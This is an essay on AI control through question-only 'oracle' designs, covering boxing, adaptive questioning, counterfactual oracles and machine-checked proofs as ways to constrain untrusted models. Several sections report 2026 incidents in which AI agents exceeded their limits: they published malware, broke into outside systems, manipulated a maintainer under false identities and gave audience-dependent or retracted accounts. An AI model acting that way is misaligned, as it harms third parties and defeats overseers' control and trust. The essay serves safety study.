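# Letting only the trusted party choose the questions an untrusted model answers

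## What it means to keep the choice of questions

Several proposals in AI safety restrict an AI system that nobody fully trusts to answering questions. A person, a program or a weaker AI model chooses the questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed an early version, called Oracle AI, in *Thinking inside the box*. Later designs apply the same division of labour to mathematical proofs, advice for human judges and software agents.

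All of these designs address the worry that an AI may be misaligned, meaning that its aims, or its habits in pursuing a task, differ from what the people responsible for it intend. A misaligned AI may have a hidden purpose, or it may have no aim beyond its assigned task but pursue it without regard for the damage. These cases can be hard to tell apart from the outside, and the designs don't require anyone to do so. They treat the answering AI as an untrusted model, though it may be well behaved. The trusted party asks the questions, and the designs assume only that it does not work against the people it serves. It may still be slow, ignorant or gullible.

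Suppose an engineer maintains a program that many companies run, and a stranger submits a patch (a proposed change to the code) that touches forty files. The engineer must approve or reject it this afternoon and cannot read it all closely. A capable AI can, but it may try to get a bad patch approved, for reasons nobody has established.

### Three powers

Asking a model a question involves three decisions: what to ask, which answers to allow, and what to do with the answer. In everyday chatbot use, people don't usually separate these decisions, and it is easy to leave one to the model without noticing.

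Suppose the engineer opens with "take me through this patch". The AI then chooses the topics. It can spend the session on renaming in thirty-eight files and pass quickly over two lines that change who can read the stored passwords. Everything it says may be true, but the engineer learns little about the two lines that matter most. If the engineer instead asks which lines, if any, change who can read the stored passwords, the AI must either point to them or make a false statement about something specific. The engineer can discover a false statement about a named piece of code in a few minutes by checking the code, whereas an omission gives them no claim to check.

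The form of the answer matters separately from the choice of question. An unrestricted AI might reply with three pages of argument, a rewritten patch or a command to paste into a terminal. An engineer who accepts only "yes" or "no" gets at most one bit per question, which is the information in an answer when both are equally likely. (If the engineer was already 90% sure of a "yes", the answer carries on average about 0.47 bits.) There are 2^k possible sequences of k such answers, so ten answers allow 1,024. A page of prose can take more forms than anyone could list, and one of them might persuade this particular engineer. The drawback of the narrow format is that the engineer gets no reasons to examine.

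It also matters how the answer is used. If the company connects the AI's "yes" directly to its release system, the AI decides whether the software is released, even though it only answers a question that a human wrote. If an engineer reviews the answer first, the "yes" is one piece of evidence, which the engineer can test, show to a colleague or ignore. But an engineer who approves whatever the AI approves has also handed the decision to the AI.

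A design can therefore leave the trusted party with some of these powers but not all. When answers are released automatically, the trusted party still chooses the question and the format but no longer decides whether to release the answer. In AI debate, where two AIs argue for opposing answers, the judge still gives the verdict, but an untrusted AI chooses which of its rival's points to challenge.

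### Boxes, monitors and the incidents of 2026

Keeping the choice of questions is different from boxing, which means cutting an AI off from every channel to the world except a supervised one. Boxing limits where the AI's output can go, but does not determine who chooses the questions on the remaining channel. Even a perfectly boxed AI could control its whole conversation with the engineer. Conversely, an AI that answers only the engineer's questions is not boxed if it can search the web while preparing its answers.

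In 2026, several developers and testers disclosed that AI agents, models that choose and carry out their own steps, had entered outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) described four incidents involving four of Anthropic's Claude models and seven test runs. Each model's task was to retrieve secret information from a fictional company's machine. The prompts ruled out internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

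The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. It reached the real internet at about its 30th action and by the 69th had decided to publish a malicious software package. It then tried one email provider after another, and looked for a phone number to register with and money to pay for one. Around action 1,400 it published the package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that scan new packages, but one leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that firm's live database. People chose the task, but the model chose each of the almost 1,900 actions in the run, with no human turn between them.

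A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) closely resembles the case of the engineer's patch. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and an OpenAI model took two. In the most serious incident, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, researched its maintainers, and used invented identities to press one of them to approve the change, who refused. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, citing Reuters, adds that a student in Texas had warned the maintainer that the patch carried malware, and that the agent then tried to discredit the student from a second account.

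These cases also help to distinguish boxing from control of the agenda, because the agents were free to pick their next step whether or not they were boxed. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, and no agent broke out of its sandbox, the sealed environment in which it ran. The models in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) were boxed, but they exploited an internal store of software packages to reach the internet, used the same store as a message board, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had confirmed similar behaviour by one of its models. Google's model also entered real companies' systems, although Google said, according to Willison (2026), that it ended each intrusion on finding that the company was real. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *More Incidents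 of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), calls such conduct "genie behavior".

A model that can only answer questions cannot register an account, publish a package, post a comment under a false name, or approach a maintainer who has asked it nothing. It could still tell the engineer to do such things, but then a person has to carry them out, and an engineer who asked about file permissions would probably wonder why the reply recommends opening a throwaway email account. OpenAI's agents got out through tools that they needed for running code, and a model that returns text and runs nothing gives an attacker much less to exploit. But somebody has to enforce the restriction, which depends on the software around the model as much as on the model, and that software can have flaws.

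In a third arrangement, an agent proposes each step and a human or automatic monitor allows or blocks it. The monitor has a veto, but the agent still decides what the monitor sees. Vetoes can work well. When Anthropic ran its new live blocking monitors over the incidents, they caught the behaviour reliably. A different set of monitors, which reads the model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the surroundings were simulated. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch its evaluation live. Its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving the system on the third day after the behaviour began.

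Having a person speak before each answer may have a further benefit. In one of Anthropic's experiments, investigators replayed the Mythos 5 run from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns had followed the reminder. A person who asks every question is likewise always the last to speak before the model answers. The result is only suggestive, since the experiment concerned an agent in the middle of an attack and an explicit instruction to stay within bounds, but it fits the idea that long stretches of unsupervised activity are part of the danger.

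### How influence returns

The standard objection is that questions and answers are a connection to the world. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on a discussion forum, gives a strong version: a sufficiently intelligent system could have a deep impact even through such limited channels, so an oracle with goals is safe only if those goals are fully compatible with human ones. If that were right, the restriction would gain nothing, because anyone able to build such an oracle could build a safe agent instead. The argument depends on how much a model can do with words alone. In the AISI case, a capable agent used public comments and false identities to argue its case, and one maintainer still refused. AISI was not much reassured, and wrote that in several cases the margin had been narrow and had depended on human vigilance. How much a model can do with words is partly a matter of measurement,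 and it helps to know the ways words can have an effect.

An untrusted model can influence events most directly through a reader who believes its answer and acts on it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view on a question of public policy, finance or health, discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, then rated it again and faced choices with real stakes, including money. The researchers gave the model a covert goal. In one condition they also told it to use manipulative tactics, and in another they told it not to deceive. A comparison group read information cards slanted the same way. Overall, the model could change both beliefs and behaviour, though the effects differed by subject and country. The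 frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how far people moved, so an engineer can't rely on spotting such tactics to stay safe.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. In its preregistered experiment, 572 people decided how to split possible lottery winnings after talking to an AI, another person or nobody. Neither kind of advice changed their decisions. But the experimenters had assured everyone that the study involved no deception, and had not set out to test an adviser with a covert goal. The result is therefore stronger evidence about ordinary advice than about the adviser the engineer has reason to fear.

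Warning people about manipulation seems to help. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that, during the conversation, pointed out the model's hidden incentives and manipulative tactics such as flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the model's objective than those of people without the interface. But a calm, technical and false statement about what line 412 does uses none of these tactics, so the engineer needs a way to check the code.

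The model's earlier answers can also influence which questions come next. This happens under adaptive questioning, where the trusted party chooses each question in light of the answers so far, as people normally do when they investigate something. If an engineer writes ten yes-or-no questions in advance, those ten get asked whatever the model says. If each answer determines the next question, there are two possible second questions, four possible third ones, and 1,023 possible questions in all. Even if the engineer wrote all of them, the model's answers select the ten that get asked. For example, if the model replies that "the only delicate part is the date handling", the engineer may well ask mostly about dates from then on.

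Commercial systems can steer a user's questions without any ill intent. *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (2025) describes a search assistant in which a model suggests three follow-up questions, based on the current question and answer, the earlier conversation and a profile of the user. A user who clicks on one lets the model choose the question. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) compared an ordinary health assistant with one that asks questions back. Users of the second spent far more of their turns answering its questions, while users of the first more often volunteered something new or changed the subject. Being steered this way is probably good for someone with a rash, but the engineer with the patch would be steered by the same system they are suspicious of.

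The third route runs in the opposite direction, because the question gives the model information. If the trusted party asks whether line 412 lets a program read files outside its own folder, the question reveals that someone has noticed line 412 and is still undecided about it. A model trying to get the patch approved can then explain away that flaw and guess which others have gone unnoticed. It may also infer who is asking and whether the question is a test.

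When Anthropic's investigators paused the recorded incidents and questioned the models, the answers depended on how they asked. A general "what's going on?" often drew a different response from a pointed question about whether the model was connected to the real internet. When they described a question to Mythos 5 as a private note that its operators would not read, the share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic does not consider the effect large, but only the supposed audience had changed. Follow-up questions also changed the answers. When the model conceded a small chance of real harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing anyway, in 56% of cases it withdrew the concession and said its surroundings were certainly simulated. This exposed a contradiction, since at least one of the two answers cannot have been an honest report, but it did not show which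 answer to believe.

Even if a model answers every question truthfully, the trusted party learns only about what it thinks to ask. Before the incidents, Anthropic had tested its models extensively, but never on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. Its first search for affected runs, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of runs that also had internet access, including the fourth incident. Similarly, the engineer might ask about passwords, network connections and file permissions, get a correct answer each time, and still approve a patch whose fault lies in the script that builds the program. Finishing with "is there anything else I should have asked?" would hand the choice of topic back to the AI, though it is a sensible question to ask an honest adviser.

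## The Oracle AI proposal of 2012: narrow questions, short answers and resets

A trusted party that controls the questions still has to choose them well. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discuss this problem in a section headed "What shall we ask?". They consider a hypothetical oracle far more intelligent than its questioners, and they expect it to be very good at persuasion. Such an oracle may misread a question and give a harmful answer in good faith, or it may understand the question and answer to serve its own ends. Most of their rules for questioning an oracle help a good deal with misreading, but less with an oracle that pursues its own ends.

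### Choosing the question

The authors divide questions into predictions, which ask what would happen if people did something, and problems, which ask how people could achieve something. They conclude that keeping to one type adds no security, because a questioner can turn either type into the other. Predictions look safer because they recommend nothing, but if someone asks a predicting oracle what a problem-solving oracle would reply to a request for a cancer cure, an accurate prediction contains the cure. Similarly, a problem-solving oracle will produce a forecast if its problem is to write the most accurate description of what would follow some event. The breadth of a question seems to matter more than its type, since the conversion only works when the question allows a detailed answer. A complete plan could answer "What would a better programmer do with this patch?" but not "Does line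 412 open a network connection?"

The form of the exchange is harder to decide. In an informal conversation the questioner can clear up misunderstandings, but the oracle can claim to have read the question in some convenient way, and can use the conversation to win people over. One could avoid conversation by asking for a finished product, such as a vaccine. *Thinking Inside the Box* argues that this would be worse, because the oracle could build in side effects that nobody would find in time. Even an oracle with no bad intentions might supply a vaccine that prevents cancer and kills the patient a year later, if the request didn't rule that out. The paper therefore keeps follow-up questions but would forbid long conversations, however interesting, that have no definite question to answer.

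The proposal also includes a way to notice a misunderstanding before anyone acts on it. The oracle would have to state some measurable consequences of its plan, such as its effect on economic indicators or life expectancy, or the amount of bulldozer use. If a plan to cure cancer needs a lot of bulldozers, something has probably gone wrong, and the questioner can see this without understanding the medicine. Once work begins, people can also stop the project if events depart from the stated figures.

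"Thinking Inside the Box" concedes that this gives no extra protection against a malicious oracle, which can write down whatever figures look normal. The engineer with the forty-file patch could do slightly better by asking which files the patched program will open and how many network connections it will make, then running it on an isolated machine and counting. The count doesn't depend on the model's honesty, but code that misbehaves only after a certain date would pass this test.

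According to the paper, the best questions have specific, easily verified answers that people can act on without changing society much, and people should be able to undo those actions. The paper treats social and cultural changes as irreversible because they are so hard to undo. It recommends avoiding some subjects altogether. Asking the oracle how to improve itself might extend its abilities, and political questions might win it allies. Asking how to control it would let it help design its own restraints.

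Finally, they want people to publish questions well in advance so that other researchers can criticise them, and they suggest that a vote might add protection. This guards against a questioner who makes a naive mistake or seeks private gain. It also keeps the oracle's answers from determining the next question. The engineer has to decide this afternoon and can't wait for comments, but a company could write a standing list of questions before any patch arrives and use the same list for every patch.

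### Short answers and a fresh start

"Thinking Inside the Box" also considers limiting the oracle to three answers: "yes", "no" and "undetermined". An honest oracle needs the third because neither "yes" nor "no" is right if, for example, the engineer asks whether the patch has cured the login fault and there never was one. Ten three-way answers allow 59,049 sequences, compared with 1,024 for ten yes-or-no answers, but they are still too short to contain an argument or a promise.

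Even so, the paper describes a way for such an oracle to influence people. Researchers who hear "undetermined" several times in a row may well drop the subject, so an oracle that gives this answer throughout one area, and clear answers in a neighbouring one, can steer a research programme from the first to the second. A false "undetermined" is also harder to expose than a false "yes". A single case where a program runs forever refutes "yes, this program always stops", but to refute "undetermined" someone has to settle the question, and they went to the oracle because they couldn't. The engineer can try to catch false answers by mixing in questions whose answers they already know, but a model that recognises those questions will answer them correctly.

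The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a different precaution, resetting the oracle to its original state as soon as it has answered. The oracle then can't adjust to how people react or build trust over weeks of good advice. It also can't give up something now for a larger gain later, because it won't remember the bargain after the reset. It can still try to manipulate the reader, but only through one message and without feedback.

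"Thinking Inside the Box" points out that a reset is less effective if the oracle can predict who will question it and how they will react. The paper therefore advises against asking repeated questions along the same lines and against letting the oracle know much about its questioners.

Resetting is much easier now than it sounded in 2012. A language model's parameters normally stay the same between sessions, and information from earlier sessions reaches the model only if the surrounding software supplies it. Opening a new session with the memory features off does roughly what Ord proposed. The condition about ignorance is harder to meet, because models are trained on enormous amounts of public text, which may well include the engineer's posts, code and arguments with colleagues.

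A reset also does not erase the questioner's memory. If the first answer persuades the engineer that only the date handling is delicate, they will carry that belief into the next session and may include it in the next question.

Ord's suggestion of resets conflicts somewhat with the paper's call for follow-up questions. Follow-ups guard against misunderstanding, while resets guard against manipulation that builds up over a conversation. A questioner can get some of both benefits by starting a new session for each follow-up and restating only the facts it needs. New sessions also help the engineer, because in Anthropic's replays a follow-up question often led the model to withdraw what it had just conceded. A fresh copy that hasn't seen the earlier exchange can't adjust its answer to fit, so the engineer can compare the two accounts. Agreement between copies is weaker evidence than agreement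 between two people, because the copies are the same model and may independently arrive at the same false story.

Some of the concern about persuasion came from informal games. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played the part of an AI in text conversations with volunteers who had to decide whether to let it out of its box. He persuaded the volunteers in both games in 2002 and in one of three later games with higher stakes. The players kept the transcripts private, and five games between people can't establish how persuasive a machine would be.

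### Four thousand questions for a model

Mathematics in 2026 is a large test of the advice to ask checkable questions. It also fits the other rules fairly well, because a theorem is specific and believing it doesn't oblige anyone to build anything. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the results in a mass release by OpenAI.

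That release came on 6 October 2026 and contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had given an internal model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported from the company's account that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. So in most cases people posed a problem, and the model worked on it alone and returned a document.

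*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Solving a special case answers a narrower question than the one posed. That does no harm when a paper is open about it, but a reader who sees only the problem's title could easily miss the difference.

OpenAI did not follow the 2012 advice about publishing questions for comment. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes consulting an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, but the advice it mentions concerned how to release the results. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts that produced them, so for nearly all the rest outsiders can't see exactly what the model was asked. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, complaining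 that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson reports that people widely mocked the sentence, and compares it to Hardy asking Ramanujan who had requested all those identities. The complaint seems odd as a point about mathematics, but it also raises the question of who should decide what a very capable model works on, which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wanted people to debate beforehand.

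OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. According to Retraction Watch, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. Another 14 papers needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics.

None of the three withdrawn papers came with code for Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Around 45% of the papers did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics. All three withdrawals go back to one mistake, which is too few to compare error rates between the papers with and without Lean code. The better argument for Lean is that it rejects a proof that depends on a wrong sign, because the step that uses the sign doesn't follow from the steps before.

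### What a proof checker certifies

A mathematician using Lean writes definitions, then a statement, then a proof detailed enough for a program called the kernel to confirm every step. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, why they wrote it, or how persuasive it sounds. An untrusted model with terrible motives could therefore still produce a proof that people should accept. A Lean check needs only the finished text, whereas an interactive proof requires a verifier to keep putting questions to the prover.

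The kernel can certify that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the reader thinks it means. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

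That slip is fairly harmless, because Lean would then reject any attempted proof. A slip in the other direction is more dangerous. Suppose a statement begins "for every whole number n greater than 2 and less than 3". No such number exists, so any conclusion follows, and the kernel will accept a one-line proof of it. The certificate would be valid but worthless to anyone who hadn't read the opening condition.

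A milder mismatch was common in the OpenAI release. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues put the share of results with a complete Lean certificate at 42%, and noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, the Xena blog reported that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For instance, one paper aims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never described the code as covering every main theorem, and the blog's author suspects that the company published what was ready. Nobody need have intended to deceive, but a reader could still have wrongly assumed that a paper's Lean code checked its main result.

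In formal mathematics, whoever writes the statement to be proved chooses the question. If a person writes it and the model supplies the proof, the model has to answer what the person asked. If the model writes both, the kernel only confirms that the model answered its own question. The safest arrangement is for people to write and examine the statement before the model starts, which they can do for many famous problems. Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics, already contains a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and Google DeepMind keeps a public repository of formally stated conjectures. Such collections come close to the published questions envisaged in the 2012 proposal.

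For other problems, the statement is very long. Xena describes a proposed formal version of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups (the exceptional cases in the classification), and considered the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right. This makes sense when mistakes are accidental, because a random error in a definition will usually make a hard theorem false and therefore unprovable. The proof is much less reassuring if whoever wrote the definitions might be dishonest, because a dishonest person would pick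 an error that made the theorem easier to prove.

The engineer would have the same difficulty. They could ask for a machine-checked proof that the patched program never reads files outside its own folder. But someone has to define "outside", and a file inside the folder may be just a link to a file elsewhere. If the definition goes by the file's name, the program could read the stored passwords through such a link and the proof would still be valid.

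The kernel may also contain mistakes. According to Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, including bugs in Lean's kernel, and people began to wonder whether a model told to prove something might exploit such a bug instead of doing the work. Breitner has not yet seen an agent try this without being explicitly asked. But a false theorem with a valid-looking certificate would be a serious failure for a system whose whole value is that nobody has to trust the prover.

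Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. Lean's creator explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) that a single command now rechecks a proof with the official kernel and four others. Separately written checkers are unlikely to share the same bug. One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof of its consistency, meaning that whatever it accepts is true in a model built from standard set theory. People used con-leche to help check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge published in November.

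Anthropic's Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof, under Breitner's heavy supervision. The 2012 rules would seem to forbid this, since an AI helped build a device for checking AIs' work, but Claude's answer could itself be checked. The older official kernel verified the consistency proof, so people did not have to rely on Claude's assurance that the new checker worked. They still rely on the official kernel, the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program, and their own reading of what the consistency proof states. To reduce the dependence on the compiler, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the translation follows the original's checking algorithm.

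Checking can also involve running something the model wrote. Xena describes a review, requested by Anthropic, of a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The reviewer compiled the proof in a sandbox, because AI-generated code could in theory delete every file on the machine. The computer then ran out of memory, and the reviewer could finish only on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory that Anthropic provided access to. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, but an independent checker of a proof this large may need to borrow equipment from the company whose work is under review.

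None of this guarantees that anyone understands the answer. Aaronson expects that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in the 372 groups of results if and when they understood them, and he takes this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre. Understanding also matters for control of the questions. A mathematician who knows only that the kernel accepted a proof may not see which problem it opens up next, and may have to ask the model what to work on. The model would then be choosing the questions.

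### Would anyone settle for answers?

Even if the restriction works, people may not want it. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people worried about AI had neglected what he called tool AI. A mapping program, for example, displays the best route, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky saw no reason why a much more capable system couldn't work the same way, calculating which action would best serve some purpose and reporting that action instead of taking it.

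Yudkowsky replied later that year that the mapping program is reassuring because its users understand roads. A planner that considers billions of possible medical treatments has to decide which few to show and which of their effects to mention. To do that well it needs a good grasp of what people care about, and if it gets this wrong, a person who reads its summary and approves the plan adds little protection. The LessWrong entry on oracles records a related argument that an oracle is already optimising for something, because it has to pick correct beliefs out of a great many incorrect ones. That seems true, but a system can select beliefs for their accuracy without selecting answers for their effect on the reader. It would need some further reason to do the second, which a developer might supply by accident in training.

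The writer Gwern Branwen made the economic form of the objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing that a system that waits for a person to approve each step will lose to one that acts on its own in trading, driving or anything else where speed matters. Branwen also argued that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose what to compute, which data to learn from and which experiments to run will learn faster than one that passively receives questions. If so, the restriction makes a system less capable as well as slower, and a company that accepts it will fall behind competitors that don't. Even a perfectly contained oracle would not protect anyone from a competitor's uncontained agent.

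Branwen's argument has held up well as a prediction of what companies would build. The systems that broke into outside computers in 2026 were agents, and developers had built and tested them as agents because customers want work done. But the mathematical results are evidence against the claim that a question-and-answer arrangement must be weak. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro service, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000, and they rule out the use of swarms of 10,000 agents, which the company had used before. People chose the problem, but the model could decide what to try and when to give up, which provides part of the benefit that Branwen attributes to agents. Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because the answer is a document that software can check. Work such as running a hospital's computers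 can't be done by submitting one problem and waiting three hours for a written answer.

The best reply to the competitiveness objection is that restricting who asks the questions can be useful even if agents do most of the work and the restriction never wins the whole market. A company can let an agent write a forty-file patch overnight, then have a different model do nothing but answer the engineer's questions about it before the code goes out. This takes an hour or so of the engineer's afternoon. A firm that releases software once a week will think that a small sacrifice compared with the harm of releasing a bad patch to every company that uses the program. But a firm whose agents produce a new patch every few minutes will find it hard to spare that time, and will be under pressure to let a program ask the questions instead.

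## The counterfactual oracle: rewarding answers that nobody reads

Developers can accidentally give an oracle a reason to influence its readers by rewarding it for accurate predictions. If people read a prediction and act on it, the oracle can score well either by describing the world correctly or by giving an answer that comes true because people acted on it.

A self-fulfilling answer is a prediction that comes true because people read it and act on it. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, give the example of a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy if it forecasts a rise and sell if it forecasts a fall, which moves prices in the forecast direction. Either forecast would be accurate, so requiring accuracy doesn't determine which one the oracle gives.

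The scoring rule might determine which forecast the oracle gives, though. Suppose that publishing "80% chance of A" makes the chance 80%, and publishing "30% chance of A" makes it 30%. Honest reporting alone doesn't favour either forecast, but maximising the expected score does. If the penalty is the squared error, the expected penalty for a correct probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at 80% and 0.21 at 30%. An oracle that maximises its expected score therefore gives 80%, whether A is a good harvest or a war. Hudson and Treutlein fear that a powerful oracle would push the world towards whatever is easiest to predict, and a world in which everyone is dead is very predictable. Checking the forecast afterwards wouldn't expose the problem, because the forecast would be correct.

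### Paying only for erased answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, try to remove the oracle's incentive to influence people. They make the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it tries to maximize its reward, and that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it, after which it could collect the maximum reward. Such an oracle would give that answer to any question. Switching it off before anyone reads the answer would remove its incentive to seek release, but also its incentive to give a helpful answer.

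Their counterfactual oracle is switched off in this way most of the time and is rewarded only rarely. Someone asks for the value of a measurable quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle writes down a number o. An erasure event E then happens at random with a small probability. If E doesn't happen, the oracle gets zero reward and its episode ends before people read o. If E happens, nobody ever reads o. An automatic system stores the number, waits three months, looks up the share price and rewards the oracle according to how close o came.

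The reward is R = I_E S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a scoring rule. A scoring rule is "proper" if the expected score is highest when the oracle reports its real expectation of F. The negative squared error, −(F − o)², is proper. Suppose F is equally likely to be 4 or 8. An answer of 6 has a squared error of 4 either way, while an answer of 8 has a squared error of 16 or 0, which averages 8. In general, the expected squared error is the variance of F plus (𝔼(F) − o)², where 𝔼 means the expected value, so it is smallest when o = 𝔼(F). Armstrong and O'Rourke give a general recipe in which any strictly convex differentiable function g yields a proper rule, S = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o).

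A proper scoring rule alone does not prevent self-fulfilling answers. The argument that it rewards honesty assumes the answer doesn't affect F, but an oracle with influential readers can improve its score by changing F. Erasure removes this incentive because the oracle's expected reward is the probability of E multiplied by the expected score when E happens, so only the erased cases count. Nobody reads o in those cases, so changing it can't change F, and 𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E). The best answer is therefore o = 𝔼(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. Persuading people to release the oracle brings it no reward, because they would have to read the answer, and the reward is zero whenever they do.

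The probability of E cancels out of this argument, so in theory very rare erasures work as well as common ones, but they slow down learning. If the system erases one answer in a hundred, a thousand training examples require 100,000 questions, and each example is available only once the outcome is known.

The method depends on several assumptions. The automatic scorer has to resist manipulation, since an erased answer still reaches it. The oracle has to pursue reward only in the current episode, or it might, as people later discussed, give answers that make its next questions easier. It also has to be pursuing reward at all. A model with another goal, such as getting the engineer to approve a bad patch, has no reason to abandon it just because answers that are read get no reward. Even then, the random draw offers some protection if the model can't predict it. If one answer in a hundred is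 erased, each false forecast has a 1% chance of reaching the scorer and counting against the model in training. That would discourage habitual lying, but a single lie about the patch that matters has a 99% chance of going unscored.

### A company that earns 6, 7.8 or 10.5

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the reward in a toy market of 26 fictional companies, whose profits range from 0 to 25 if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing a forecast changes a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6, publishing a forecast of o changes its profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × o = 4.2 + 0.6o.

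The first case is an ordinary predictor that its developers score on published forecasts. It forecasts 6 and the company earns 7.8. After correction it forecasts 7.8 and the company earns 8.88, so next time it forecasts 8.88 and the company earns about 9.53. Each round closes 40% of the remaining gap to 10.5, where the forecasts settle because o = 4.2 + 0.6o. At that point the forecast is exactly right, and the company earns 75% more than it would have without a forecast. Routine error correction is enough to bring the predictor there without any planning on its part.

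The counterfactual oracle forecasts a profit of 6. When people read this forecast, the company earns 7.8. Under the formula, a company's actual profit is 30% above the oracle's forecast when people read it. The oracle never corrects this error because it learns only from erased forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, on this reward. Its error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones.

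The oracle no longer has an incentive to influence the market, but its answer still affects the market when published. The published 6 still adds 1.8 to the company's profit. If an honest forecast that a bank is in trouble would start a run on the bank, the counterfactual oracle's forecast will start one too. The people who publish the answer have to consider its effects, because the oracle's reward doesn't depend on them. The experiment confirms that the reward teaches the network the number that the algebra predicts, but it provides little evidence about manipulation, since a network this small had no means of persuading anyone.

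The answer's usefulness depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who wants the actual profit gets the wrong number. If they know the market's formula, they can work out the actual profit, 7.8, in private, but publishing 7.8 would move the profit to 8.88, and readers have no such formula for real markets. An investor who only wants to know which company will do best can still use the forecasts, because in this market they rank the companies correctly. For facts that don't depend on readers, such as whether line 412 opens a network connection, the counterfactual and actual answers are the same.

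Counterfactual answers are better for warnings. If an oracle predicts that a bridge will collapse and the town then repairs it, the forecast turns out to be false. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts therefore has an incentive to avoid warnings that people would heed. A counterfactual oracle reports what would happen if nobody heard the warning, which is what the town needs to know. Holtman (2021) likewise argues in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions.

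### What can people ask it?

The counterfactual oracle can give answers of any length, whereas the low-bandwidth oracle, the other design in the 2017 paper, must choose from a short list. One erasure can also cover many questions if the system adds up their scores. But each question needs an outcome that software can measure. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work gets useful information only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure.

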